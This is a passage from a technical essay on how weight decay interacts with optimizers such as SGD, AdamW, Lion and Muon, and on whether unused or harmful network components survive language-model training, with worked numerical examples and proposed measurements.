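Exempting one parameter from decay can also affect other parameters. Suppose a multiplier without decay acts on a matrix W with decay. Doubling the multiplier and halving the matrix leaves the output unchanged, so both have the same marginal contribution. At a stationary point, this contribution would have to equal zero for the multiplier and λ‖W‖² for the matrix, so there is no stationary point with a nonzero W. During training, the matrix tends to shrink and the multiplier to grow, while their product stays useful. The same applies to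 the gain of a normalization layer if it has no decay and feeds directly into a matrix that does.

Switching decay off late in training has milder effects. In the one-weight example, the weight's marginal contribution would fall to zero, but its removal effect would hardly change. Parts that had already decayed would stay small unless the loss gradient made them grow again. In some image experiments, D’Angelo and colleagues continued training at a low learning rate with no decay.

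However, fine-tuning without weight decay could leave previously useful parts of the network unused. If the fine-tuning data never activates a neuron that was useful in the original training, the neuron keeps its weights but has no effect on the new loss. The same would be true of reinforcement learning without decay, where the training signal is a reward. In both cases, a component's survival is at best evidence that it was useful in the earlier stage.

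### Comparing matched networks

The GPT-2 runs by D'Angelo and colleagues come close to showing how much decay matters for individual components, but the researchers compared only the losses of whole networks. A direct test would train two networks from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, one with decay and one without. The network without decay would follow the adjusted learning-rate schedule, so that both had the same effective rate, and both would use 32-bit numbers. A final stretch at a very low learning rate would reduce the noise.

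Researchers could then scale up each neuron and attention head slightly, separately remove each one, and record the change in training loss each time. Near a stationary point, scaling a component up should lower the loss in the network trained with decay and barely change it in the other, as the algebra requires. It would be more informative to compare how many components can be removed from each network without raising the training loss. If that number were much larger in the network without decay, it would be good evidence that decay removes useless parts in practice. If it were about the same in both, the loss and the growth of the other weights would probably be enough to remove most useless parts without decay.

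## How Adam's per-parameter scaling changes the argument

The balance identity describes a point where weight decay cancels the plain gradient of the training loss. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by √v, the typical size of that weight's gradient over recent steps. So the result depends on whether Adam also divides the decay by √v.

With an L2 penalty, the balance identity holds with the original λ if v changes slowly. Adam receives g + λw in place of g, so the average step is zero only where g + λw averages to zero. Adam's per-parameter scaling changes how fast a weight reaches that point but not where it stops. *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam* (2026) analyses this version by treating g + λw as the gradient of the regularized loss, and notes that the analysis does not cover AdamW.

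AdamW applies weight decay without dividing it by Adam's per-parameter scaling factor. Loshchilov and Hutter found that this reduced image classifiers' error on new images by about 15%. But AdamW's stationary points differ from those of the regularized loss.

### The AdamW fixed point

At a stationary point of AdamW, the scaled gradient and the decay cancel on average:

average of m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε) = −λwᵢ.

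Suppose that v barely changes from step to step, which is roughly true when it averages over many noisy minibatches. Then √v can come out of the average, and what remains is the mean gradient gᵢ. Leaving out the tiny constant ε,

gᵢ = −λ wᵢ √vᵢ.

*Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same condition. Multiplying by −wᵢ and adding up over a component gives

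marginal contribution = λ Σ √vᵢ wᵢ².

This is still positive for any surviving component. A weight whose gradient is always zero gets no push, so it decays to zero as before. But the amount is different because each weight now has its own decay coefficient, λ√vᵢ. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that if √v were fixed, AdamW would take the same steps as an optimizer with the penalty (λ/2) Σ √vᵢ wᵢ². They caution that in practice Adam changes its scaling at every step.

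The required contribution can be tiny. The table compares two weights of 0.05 with λ = 0.1.

| | √v | Mean gradient required (size) | Marginal contribution required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, first weight | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| AdamW, second weight | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Plain gradient descent, either weight | – | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the second weight, AdamW's λ of 0.1 has the same effect as an L2 coefficient of one millionth. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) derives a gap in the same direction for a theoretical model, where Adam with an L2 penalty has a far smaller effective decay coefficient than AdamW.

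Since Adam's steps depend on how consistent a gradient is and not on its scale, no fixed amount of loss reduction could be necessary under AdamW. Dividing the fixed-point condition by √v gives

|gᵢ| / √vᵢ = λ|wᵢ|,

so a weight of 0.05 needs a mean gradient that is 0.5% of its typical minibatch gradient.

A weight that affects the loss on only a small fraction of batches can therefore be large. Suppose a weight's gradient is −0.001 on 1% of batches and zero on the rest. The mean is −0.00001 and √v is 0.0001, a ratio of 0.1, which can maintain a weight of 1. Plain gradient descent with the same λ would maintain a weight of only 0.0001. Under AdamW, a large weight that survives probably lowers the loss, but it may lower it only slightly.

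The condition still rules out neurons that cancel each other. If two ReLU neurons have the same input direction, the gradients of their output weights are proportional on every batch. Dividing by √v removes the difference in scale, so both output weights get the same update. They must therefore be equal at a fixed point, which rules out opposite signs. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, allows any split between duplicates whose output weights have the same sign.

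The original identity is easy to restore by scaling the decay by the same factor as the gradient. *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023) does this while keeping the decay out of Adam's running averages. The factor then cancels at a fixed point, leaving g = −λw.

### The limit without gradient noise

The formula with √v relies on minibatch noise to keep v steady. If every step uses the whole dataset, √v approaches the size of the gradient itself, and Adam's scaled gradient approaches +1 or −1. The update with decay is then

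w − η·sign(g) − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ·(−sign(g)/λ).

Each step moves the weight a fraction ηλ of the way towards 1/λ or −1/λ, whichever lies in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that starts between these two values therefore stays between them.

Xie and Li (2024) prove a corresponding theorem for AdamW itself in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. It assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, that β₁ is no larger than β₂, that the learning rate never increases but its sum over all steps is infinite, and that the weights converge. The limit then satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for minimizing the training loss L with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

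Under these conditions, each weight either has zero gradient or sits at the bound with the loss pushing it outwards. The marginal contribution of a component is therefore

(1/λ) Σ |gᵢ|,

and weights inside the bound add nothing to it. With λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, far above most weights in a typical network. Nearly every weight would then have a marginal contribution of zero, as in training without decay.

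Yet the decay is still acting on these weights. Take the earlier one-weight loss, L = ½(w − 1)², with λ = 0.1. Plain gradient descent stops at 0.909, but AdamW goes all the way to 1. If we approximate AdamW by sign updates, the weight hovers around 1, taking about 55% of its steps up and 45% down. The surplus of upward steps offsets the decay. As the learning rate falls, the weight stays closer to 1, and both the gradient and √v shrink towards zero, but their ratio still averages −0.1. The weight is maintained by the ratio of two vanishing quantities. (With λ = 2 the bound is 0.5. The weight stops there with a gradient of −0.5 and a marginal contribution of 0.25.)

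A weight that never affects the loss has no such surplus, so it still shrinks to zero, unlike in training without decay.

Xie and Li tested the bound by training a two-layer transformer on a small text dataset, using all the data at every step. With λ at 1 or 2, the bound held when β₁ and β₂ were equal and when they were 0.9 and 0.95. At the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, the largest weights exceeded the bound because the weights decayed too fast given how slowly v changes. When each batch contained half the dataset, the largest weight still approached 1/λ.

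They don't expect weights to reach the bound when the gradients are very noisy, because the noise makes √v much larger than the mean gradient. Defazio points out that language models' minibatch gradients are mostly noise even near a minimum, because the training text is itself unpredictable. For layers followed by normalization, where noise and decay balance, his estimate of the largest weights comes to about 0.039 at the typical settings used earlier, far below 10. The condition with a steady √v therefore describes language models better than the limit without noise.

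### When updates push a weight the wrong way

Both versions of the argument so far guarantee that a surviving component doesn't raise the loss at the margin. This guarantee can fail when v fluctuates along with the gradient.

The extreme case is an optimizer that uses only the sign of each minibatch gradient, as Adam does when β₁ and β₂ are both zero. Suppose a weight's gradient is −1 on 90% of batches and +20 on the other 10%. The mean is −0.9 + 2 = +1.1, so increasing the weight raises the average loss. But sign updates increase the weight on 90% of batches and decrease it on 10%, a net upward push of 0.8η per step. With λ = 0.1, decay balances this push at w = 8, so the weight survives even though its marginal contribution there is −8.8, which means it raises the training loss.

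If v were steady instead, √v would be about 6.4 and the scaled gradient would average 1.1/6.4 = 0.17. The weight would settle at −1.7, where its marginal contribution is +1.9. Adam at its usual settings also moves the weight in the right direction in this example, because even with β₂ = 0.95, v averages over about 20 batches, which typically include two of the large gradients.

Large gradients are more of a problem when they are rarer. Suppose the gradient is +2,000 on every thousandth batch and −1 on all the others, so the mean is again positive, at about 1. The table shows how far Adam moves the weight in each direction over 1,000 steps with β₁ = 0.9, in multiples of η.

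| β₂ | Movement up | Movement down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 789 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 16 | 25 |

With β₂ = 0.95, v returns to its usual level within about 240 steps of the large gradient, and Adam then takes full-sized steps in the wrong direction until the next large gradient. With β₂ = 0.999, v stays high between large gradients, so the weight moves in the right direction overall.

Reddi and colleagues published a counterexample of this kind in 2018. One of n minibatches has a gradient of n, the others have a gradient of −1, and the weight must stay between −1 and 1. The best value is −1, but for any usual choice of β₁ and β₂, Adam goes to +1 if n is large enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues reply in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) that people choose β₂ after they know the problem. They prove that for a fixed problem, Adam without weight decay gets close to a point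 of zero gradient if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. Smaller batches need a larger β₂. They cite results for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 or more.

Adding weight decay doesn't restore convergence in general. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) shows that for every fixed choice of β₁, β₂ and λ, there is a case in which AdamW takes a weight to −2 although −4 would be best. This is a failure of optimization, but it isn't an example of a harmful part surviving, because the weight is too small in magnitude and increasing its magnitude would still lower the loss.

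Less extreme gradients can also shift the fixed point. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) shows that Adam can reach a point of zero gradient when every step uses the whole dataset. With minibatches, it typically settles elsewhere, at a zero of what *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) calls the Adam vector field, which describes Adam's average movement. In *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), Dereich, Do and colleagues prove that for a class of simple quadratic losses, Adam without decay finds the minimum if and only if the data are distributed symmetrically. The error is at most proportional to (1 − β₂)/M, where M is the batch size. For a batch size of 32 and β₂ = 0.95, they estimate that ordinary noise hides this error until the learning rate falls below about 1/400,000.

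An error that is small by that standard may still matter here, because the push that balances the decay is small too. Let S be the skewness of a weight's minibatch gradient, a standard measure of asymmetry that is zero for a symmetric distribution. If the mean gradient is zero and v fluctuates only a little, the scaled gradient still averages about

−½ S (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) / (1 − β₁β₂).

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, this is −0.017S. A weight of 0.05 needs a push of 0.005, so a skewness of 0.3 could maintain it even if the mean gradient were zero, and a larger skewness could maintain it even if the weight slightly raised the loss. With β₂ = 0.999, the skewness would have to be about 10. Larger batches make gradients more symmetric, so how often this happens in large models has to be measured.

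Gradient clipping, one of the exceptions Millidge granted, can cause the same error without Adam. If an optimizer clips the gradients of −1 and +20 to a magnitude of at most 5, their mean changes from +1.1 to −0.4. Engineers usually clip the length of the whole gradient instead of each entry. This preserves the direction of each batch's gradient but reduces the influence of batches with large gradients. This kind of clipping helps a harmful weight survive only if the batches on which the weight does the most damage also have unusually large gradients overall.

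### Lion, Muon and cautious weight decay

Lion, an optimizer discovered by automated search, averages gradients over many batches and then uses only the sign of the average. It would therefore usually get the example with gradients of −1 and +20 right, but it can still fail if the large gradients are further apart than the number of batches it averages over. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cautious Weight Decay* that Lion with weight decay minimizes the loss subject to every weight being between −1/λ and 1/λ, the same problem as in the theorem about AdamW.

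A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Muon normalizes each update by setting all the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to 1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay minimizes the loss under the constraint that every singular value of the weight matrix is at most 1/λ. Their bound on the distance from such a solution includes a noise term that shrinks only with larger batches. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes an equivalent interpretation, in which each step moves the matrix part of the way towards the edge of the allowed region, like the sign update above.

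For Muon, the marginal contribution of a whole weight matrix at a solution is the sum of the gradient's singular values divided by λ, so it is never negative. The same conditions imply that no row or column has a negative marginal contribution, but a single weight can have one, as in this example with two neurons, two inputs and λ = 0.1.

| | Weight | Push from the loss | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
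| Neuron 1, input 1 | 8 | 1.34 | 10.72 |
| Neuron 1, input 2 | −6 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Neuron 2, input 1 | 6 | 1.32 | 7.92 |
| Neuron 2, input 2 | 8 | 0.26 | 2.08 |

Each neuron's incoming weights have a total marginal contribution of 10, although strengthening one of the four weights would raise the loss. If minibatch noise dominated and were equally strong in every direction, Muon would scale the mean gradient by a single factor for the whole matrix. The original balance identity would then hold within each matrix, and each matrix would have its own λ. In that respect, Muon would fit the argument better than AdamW.

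Cautious weight decay removes the balance. It shrinks a weight only when the optimizer's step would move the weight towards zero or leave it unchanged, so the decay never opposes the loss. Chen, Li and colleagues prove, for idealized versions of several optimizers, that training then approaches points where the gradient of the original loss is zero, so every component has a marginal contribution of zero at those points.

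Cautious weight decay still removes idle weights. Once the gradient is zero, the decay keeps moving the network through other settings with zero gradient, until no nearby zero-gradient setting has some smaller weights and no larger ones. It would also remove two neurons that cancel each other, since both could shrink without changing the output. The method therefore removes many useless parts, even though the balance identity gives no information about the parts that remain.

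Chen and colleagues tested this change on language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it generally lowered the final loss with AdamW, Lion and Muon. *IMU-1* (2026) combines it with an optimizer similar to Muon in a training recipe for small language models.

Most large models still use more conventional methods, as far as outsiders can tell. In a June 2026 version of their paper, Dereich and colleagues list the optimizers of prominent language models, including the 28 that scored highest on one index. Several leading developers have not disclosed theirs, but every disclosed optimizer is a form of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Most of the AdamW entries with published settings use β₂ = 0.95. Models trained with Muon still use AdamW for their biases.

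Fixed norms may become a serious alternative to weight decay. In one comparison at 8 billion parameters, the fixed-norm version of Muon from Wen and colleagues ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

### Measuring contributions in a model trained with AdamW

The theory leaves it unclear how many components of a large AdamW model lower the loss at the margin, but this is measurable. Researchers could take a model's final checkpoint and average the gradient of the training loss over a large sample of its training data, with the weights held still. For each neuron and attention head C, they would then compute

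−w_C · ∇_C L

and compare it with the prediction λ Σ √vᵢ wᵢ². The values of v are available if the developers saved the state of the optimizer. Biases and other parameters exempt from decay should be left out, and for scale-invariant weights the answer is zero in advance.

The sample has to be large because the signal is weak. A single weight of 0.05 should have a mean gradient of 0.5% of its typical minibatch gradient, and an estimate two standard errors away from zero would take about 160,000 batches of the size used in training. A whole neuron with 768 such weights needs only about 200 batches for the same precision if the noise is independent across weights, or more if it is correlated. Even then, about 2% of neurons with exactly the predicted contribution would appear harmful by chance. In a model with 98,304 neurons, that is more than 2,000, so researchers should measure any apparently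 harmful neuron again on fresh data.

If most components came close to the prediction, the argument from weight decay would apply to AdamW, but components would need to contribute less to survive. Components with reliably negative values would be surviving even though strengthening them raises the loss, and their gradients could be checked for skewness. Values close to zero would be harder to interpret, because noise might be maintaining the weights, or training might have stopped before the loss and the decay balanced.

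## Networks whose training stops before convergence

Developers usually stop training a large language model after a planned amount of text, whether or not the loss and the decay have come into balance. The balance identity is then approximate at best. A weaker statement holds at every step of training and can be derived by writing out how the updates produced the current weights.

### The weights as a sum of past gradients

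The plain update multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and subtracts η times the minibatch gradient. Two steps from the starting weights w₀ give

w₂ = (1 − ηλ)²w₀ − η(1 − ηλ)g₀ − ηg₁,

and T steps give

w_T = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ w₀ − η Σₜ (1 − ηλ)^(T−1−t) gₜ,

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The first term is the decayed initialization. The second is a sum of all past gradients, in which older gradients count for less. A gradient from 1/(ηλ) steps ago has about 37% of the influence of the latest one. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, derive the same formula for AdamW, with Adam's rescaled gradients in place of the plain ones.

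Once the initialization has faded, the coefficients in the sum add up to about 1/λ. Taking the inner product with the current weights of a component C then gives

λ‖w_C‖² ≈ −w_C · (weighted average of C's past gradients).

This is the balance identity with an average over recent training in place of the current gradient. The right side is the average rate at which the loss on each earlier step's minibatch would have fallen if a little of the component's present weights had been added to the network at that step. So if a component still has sizeable weights after long training, adding to them in this way would have lowered the minibatch loss on average over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. The component may not be useful now, and some of that average reduction may have come from minibatch noise.

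For gradient flow, which has infinitely small steps and no noise, a second formula gives the component's usefulness at the present moment. If time is the number of steps multiplied by η, then

marginal contribution = λ‖w_C‖² + ½ × (rate of change of ‖w_C‖²).

At a stationary point the last term is zero, which leaves the balance identity. Elsewhere, the speed at which a component shrinks indicates whether the loss gradient is slowing or speeding its decay. For example, with η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and a component whose squared weights sum to 4, decay alone would lower that sum by 0.00024 per step. If the sum falls by only 0.00012 per step, the marginal contribution is 0.2, so the component still lowers the loss, though by less than the 0.4 needed to keep its size. If it falls by 0.00036 per step, the marginal contribution is −0.2, and the loss gradient is also shrinking the component.

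### How long an unsupported component lasts

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, a weight with no gradient halves in about 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, 5% of it remains. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero over the run, its average is half as large and 22% of the weight remains.

The schedule matters even more for a component that loses its support late in training. The table shows how much of the component remains at the end of a 100,000-step run.

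| Steps left when support ended | Constant learning rate | Linear fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (never supported) | 5% | 22% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 69% |
| 25,000 | 47% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 99% |

Lowering the learning rate also slows the removal of useless parts. A part that stopped helping three quarters of the way through training would be almost intact at the end.

### Decay timescales in language-model training

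Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a small language model on datasets of different sizes. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, but the best decay timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant. If developers scale λ this way and keep the number of passes the same, training on a larger dataset takes more steps but spans no more timescales, so the network ends no closer to balance.

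Large language models mostly see each text only once or a few times, so Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured the timescale as a share of the whole run. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The best share depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. It was about 1 at one token per parameter and fell roughly with the inverse square root of that number. (They give 0.01 for 1,000 tokens per parameter, although their fitted exponent implies about 0.03.)

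Their learning rate rose during the first 10% of training and then fell linearly to zero. Combining this schedule with the inverse square root gives the following estimates of how much of an unsupported component remains.

| Tokens per parameter | Timescale as share of run | Never supported | No support in last half | No support in last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 11% | 54% | 86% |
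| 200 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 14% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | almost 0% | 1% | 33% |

A model usually reaches a given loss with the least computation when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, parts left over from the first half of training can easily survive even though they no longer lower the loss. Models meant for wide use often train on far more text, which gives weight decay time to remove these early leftovers but not those from late in training.

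These estimates assume the best λ, but many developers use 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the best values at 20 tokens per parameter were 0.5 for two Llama-2 models and 1.0 for a larger one. If the best λ is 0.5 and leaves 11% of an unsupported weight, a λ of 0.1 leaves 64%.

Developers also choose these settings to get a low loss, which doesn't require balance. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero consistently beat other schedules at about 20 tokens per parameter. A 610-million-parameter model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 with a final learning rate of 10% of the peak. They attribute the advantage to a compromise between moving away from the initialization early in training and averaging out gradient noise later.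 The same schedule nearly stops weight decay at the end of training.

The unrolled formula correctly adds up the gradient updates that produced a component, but it doesn't predict what the network would look like if some of those updates had been absent. It treats past gradients as given, although each gradient depended on the weights at the time, as Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge in their study of timescales. Without those updates, the later gradients would have been different too.

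### A recent large model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an unusually detailed analysis of how long the weights take to reach equilibrium. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens. The optimizer was AdamC, Defazio's version of AdamW, which lowers λ in proportion to the learning rate. The fraction of each weight lost per step therefore depends on the square of the learning rate. If s is the learning rate as a share of its peak and δ is the fraction lost per step at the peak, the squared norm moves 63% of the way to its equilibrium once

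2δ × (sum of s² over the steps) = 1.

Here δ was 0.00018, so at the peak learning rate this takes about 2,800 steps. An unsupported weight takes twice as long, about 5,500 steps, to shrink to 37% of its size. The warmup lasted 3,547 steps, or 0.75% of pretraining, so all of pretraining took about 473,000 steps.

Adding up s² over the published schedule gives about 32 decay timescales, so almost none of the initialization can remain. But Reflection AI points out that the late part of the schedule adds little decay. By the same calculation, a component that lost its support with half of pretraining left would keep 9% of its size, one that lost it with 38% left would keep half, and one that lost it with a quarter left would keep 91%. Beam can therefore contain almost no unused components left over from early in pretraining, but it could contain many from the last third.

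Reflection AI analyses the equilibrium between noisy updates and weight decay, so reaching it would not mean that every component lowers the loss. The report calculates the time needed to reach equilibrium from the optimizer's settings rather than measuring it in the trained model.

### Learning-rate schedules and moving targets

Changing the learning rate can also move the stationary point. *Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) compares two versions of weight decay under plain gradient descent. In the usual version, each step removes a fraction ηλ of each weight, where η is the learning rate, so the stationary point is where g = −λw at any learning rate. In the other, each step removes a fixed fraction δ, so the stationary point is where g = −(δ/η)w, which shifts whenever η changes.

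In the one-weight network with L = ½(w − 1)² and δ fixed at 0.01, the stationary point moves from 0.909 to 0.5 to 0.091 as the learning rate η falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. Xie and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a fixed δ cannot converge to any nonzero stationary point if the learning rate keeps changing by at least some fixed amount at every step. A learning rate that falls smoothly to zero doesn't meet this condition, because its changes eventually become smaller than any fixed amount. Even then, the stationary point keeps moving while the weights' steps get shorter.

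AdamC moves the stationary point in the other direction. When the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, so does λ, which moves the stationary point in the one-weight example from 0.909 to 0.990. By the end of Beam's pretraining, λ had fallen at least a thousandfold, so a component in balance would have needed almost no marginal contribution.

When the learning rate η changes during training, no schedule can keep both equilibria fixed, because the balance between loss and decay requires a constant weight decay coefficient λ, while the balance between noise and decay requires λ to change in proportion to η. In a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary weight decay, Defazio found that the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm followed its moving equilibrium closely for most of training but lagged behind it near the end.

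How quickly weights approach a fixed stationary point depends on the curvature of the loss. If the curvature in some direction is h, Xie and colleagues show that gradient descent needs on the order of

1 / (η(h + λ))

steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that is about 3,000 steps for a curvature of 1 and 33,000 for a curvature of zero. Networks have a few directions with high curvature and a great many with almost none. The directions that matter most to the loss settle first, and those in which only decay acts settle last. Stopping early therefore does the most harm to the part of the argument that says useless components disappear.

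### Weights that never settle

More training may not make the weights converge either. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. They estimated the gradient of the training loss from about 160,000 images at a time, which left little minibatch noise. Whenever the learning rate stayed constant, the loss levelled off, but the length of the gradient hardly changed. Extending one run from 90 to 300 epochs didn't reduce it, and lower learning rates made it larger. The language model Transformer-XL behaved the same way. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, which the network could fit almost perfectly, the gradient did go to zero.

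The balance identity requires a gradient of length λ‖w‖, so a nonzero gradient alone does not contradict it. But the gradients in the ImageNet experiment were too large to satisfy it. With λ = 0.0001, a common value for such networks, a gradient of length 0.5 would need a weight norm of 5,000. In a network with about 44 million weights, a typical weight would then need a magnitude of about 0.75, which is implausibly large.

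Zhang and colleagues propose that the weights keep moving while their distribution becomes steady. The chance of finding the weights in any given region then stops changing, although the weights themselves do not stop. In a steady distribution, a training step leaves the average of every continuous function of the weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why the loss levels off. Applied to the weights of a component and to their squared norm, it gives two time-averaged versions of the balance identity for SGD:

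average of g_C = −λ × average of w_C

average marginal contribution = λ × average of ‖w_C‖² − (η/2) × average of ‖g_C + λw_C‖²

The last term is the noise correction from the discussion of weight size, now including the decay. It also appears without noise if the steps are long enough to overshoot.

With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of about 1.82, the one-weight network never converges if its weight starts at 0.8. Each step moves the weight to the other side of the stationary point, at the same distance from it, so the weight alternates between two values forever.

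| Weight | Gradient | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | −0.200 | 0.160 |
| 1.018 | 0.018 | −0.019 |
| Average: 0.909 | −0.091 | 0.071 |

The average gradient is −0.1 times the average weight, which matches the first formula. In the second formula, λ times the average squared weight is 0.084, and subtracting the correction of 0.013 leaves 0.071. If training stops when the weight is 1.018, strengthening the weight slightly would raise the loss, although the same change would lower the loss on average over the cycle. Averaging contributions measured at several checkpoints would avoid this problem.

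The theory behind the steady distribution is incomplete. For SGD with a constant learning rate, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the average change in loss per step shrinks towards zero. Long-run averages might still drift, and the paper cites an example from a more general class of systems in which they never settle. Zhang and colleagues also prove that once the loss has levelled off away from a stationary point, a small enough learning rate lowers the average loss on the next step. A run that ends with a falling learning rate is therefore leaving one steady distribution and may stop before it reaches another.

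Weights that keep overshooting are probably a smaller problem for the argument than slow decay. Overshooting happens where the loss is steep, and a component in a steep direction clearly affects the loss. A component that doesn't affect the loss gets no gradient from it, so it only shrinks, at the rate set by the schedule.

### A strategy that appears and fades

A network can change how it solves a task so late in training that a run may stop partway through the change. In the handwriting task of Singh and colleagues, copying from the matching drawing and the hybrid strategy that replaced it coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences (about steps 94,000 to 625,000, at 32 sequences per step). A network whose training stopped in that range would have contained both strategies.

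The training loss, not weight decay, removed the copying strategy. Singh and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001, and they mention no weight decay in describing their set-up. Even with a λ of 0.1, the decay timescale would have been a million steps, longer than the period of overlap. The first-layer heads survived, but they lost the structure that a researcher would have found in them earlier.

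The strategies also helped each other. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where only copying worked, it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer from the end of a normal run and kept that layer fixed, it quickly learned to copy. The second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, if they took it from the middle of training. So the strategy that supports a shared component can differ from the one the component appears to serve.

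Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a small mathematical model. Two strategies share two vectors, each strategy also has a private vector, and the loss penalizes having both private vectors at once. The faster strategy's private vector grows first, then shrinks back to zero as the slower strategy takes over. The model trains by plain gradient descent without decay, so a vector can shrink only when making it slightly smaller lowers the loss. Stopping during the decline would therefore leave a part that used to lower the loss but now raises it.

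The copying strategy faded much more slowly in larger networks and had not disappeared by the end of the run. Together with the slow clean-up in grokking, this example suggests that a network can still be replacing one solution with another long after it starts performing well, although extrapolating from handwritten characters to language models would be risky.

### Is a large training run close enough to balance?

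In the final training run of a large model, whether weight decay removes an idle component probably depends on when it became idle. A long run such as Beam's includes enough decay to remove components that have been idle since early in training, but not those that became idle in roughly the last third. No published measurement establishes how many of these later ones there are.

The measurement proposed for AdamW models could settle this if researchers repeated it over time. At several checkpoints from the last third of the run, they would compute for each neuron and attention head

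ratio = marginal contribution / (λ Σ √vᵢ wᵢ²),

using the value of λ in force at that step. They would also record how fast the component's weights were shrinking. At η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an idle component loses 14% of its size in 5,000 steps, so checkpoints that far apart would be enough until the learning rate becomes very low.

| Ratio | Size of the weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
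| Near 1 | Steady | The loss balances the decay |
| Near 0 | Shrinking at the decay rate | The component is idle |
| Near 0 | Steady | Noise maintains the component |
| Below 0 | Shrinking faster than the decay rate | The loss is removing the component |

If most components had a ratio near 1, the run would be close enough to balance for the argument to apply to them. If many were shrinking and had a ratio near or below 0, training would have stopped too early, and the finished model would contain parts that no longer lower the loss.
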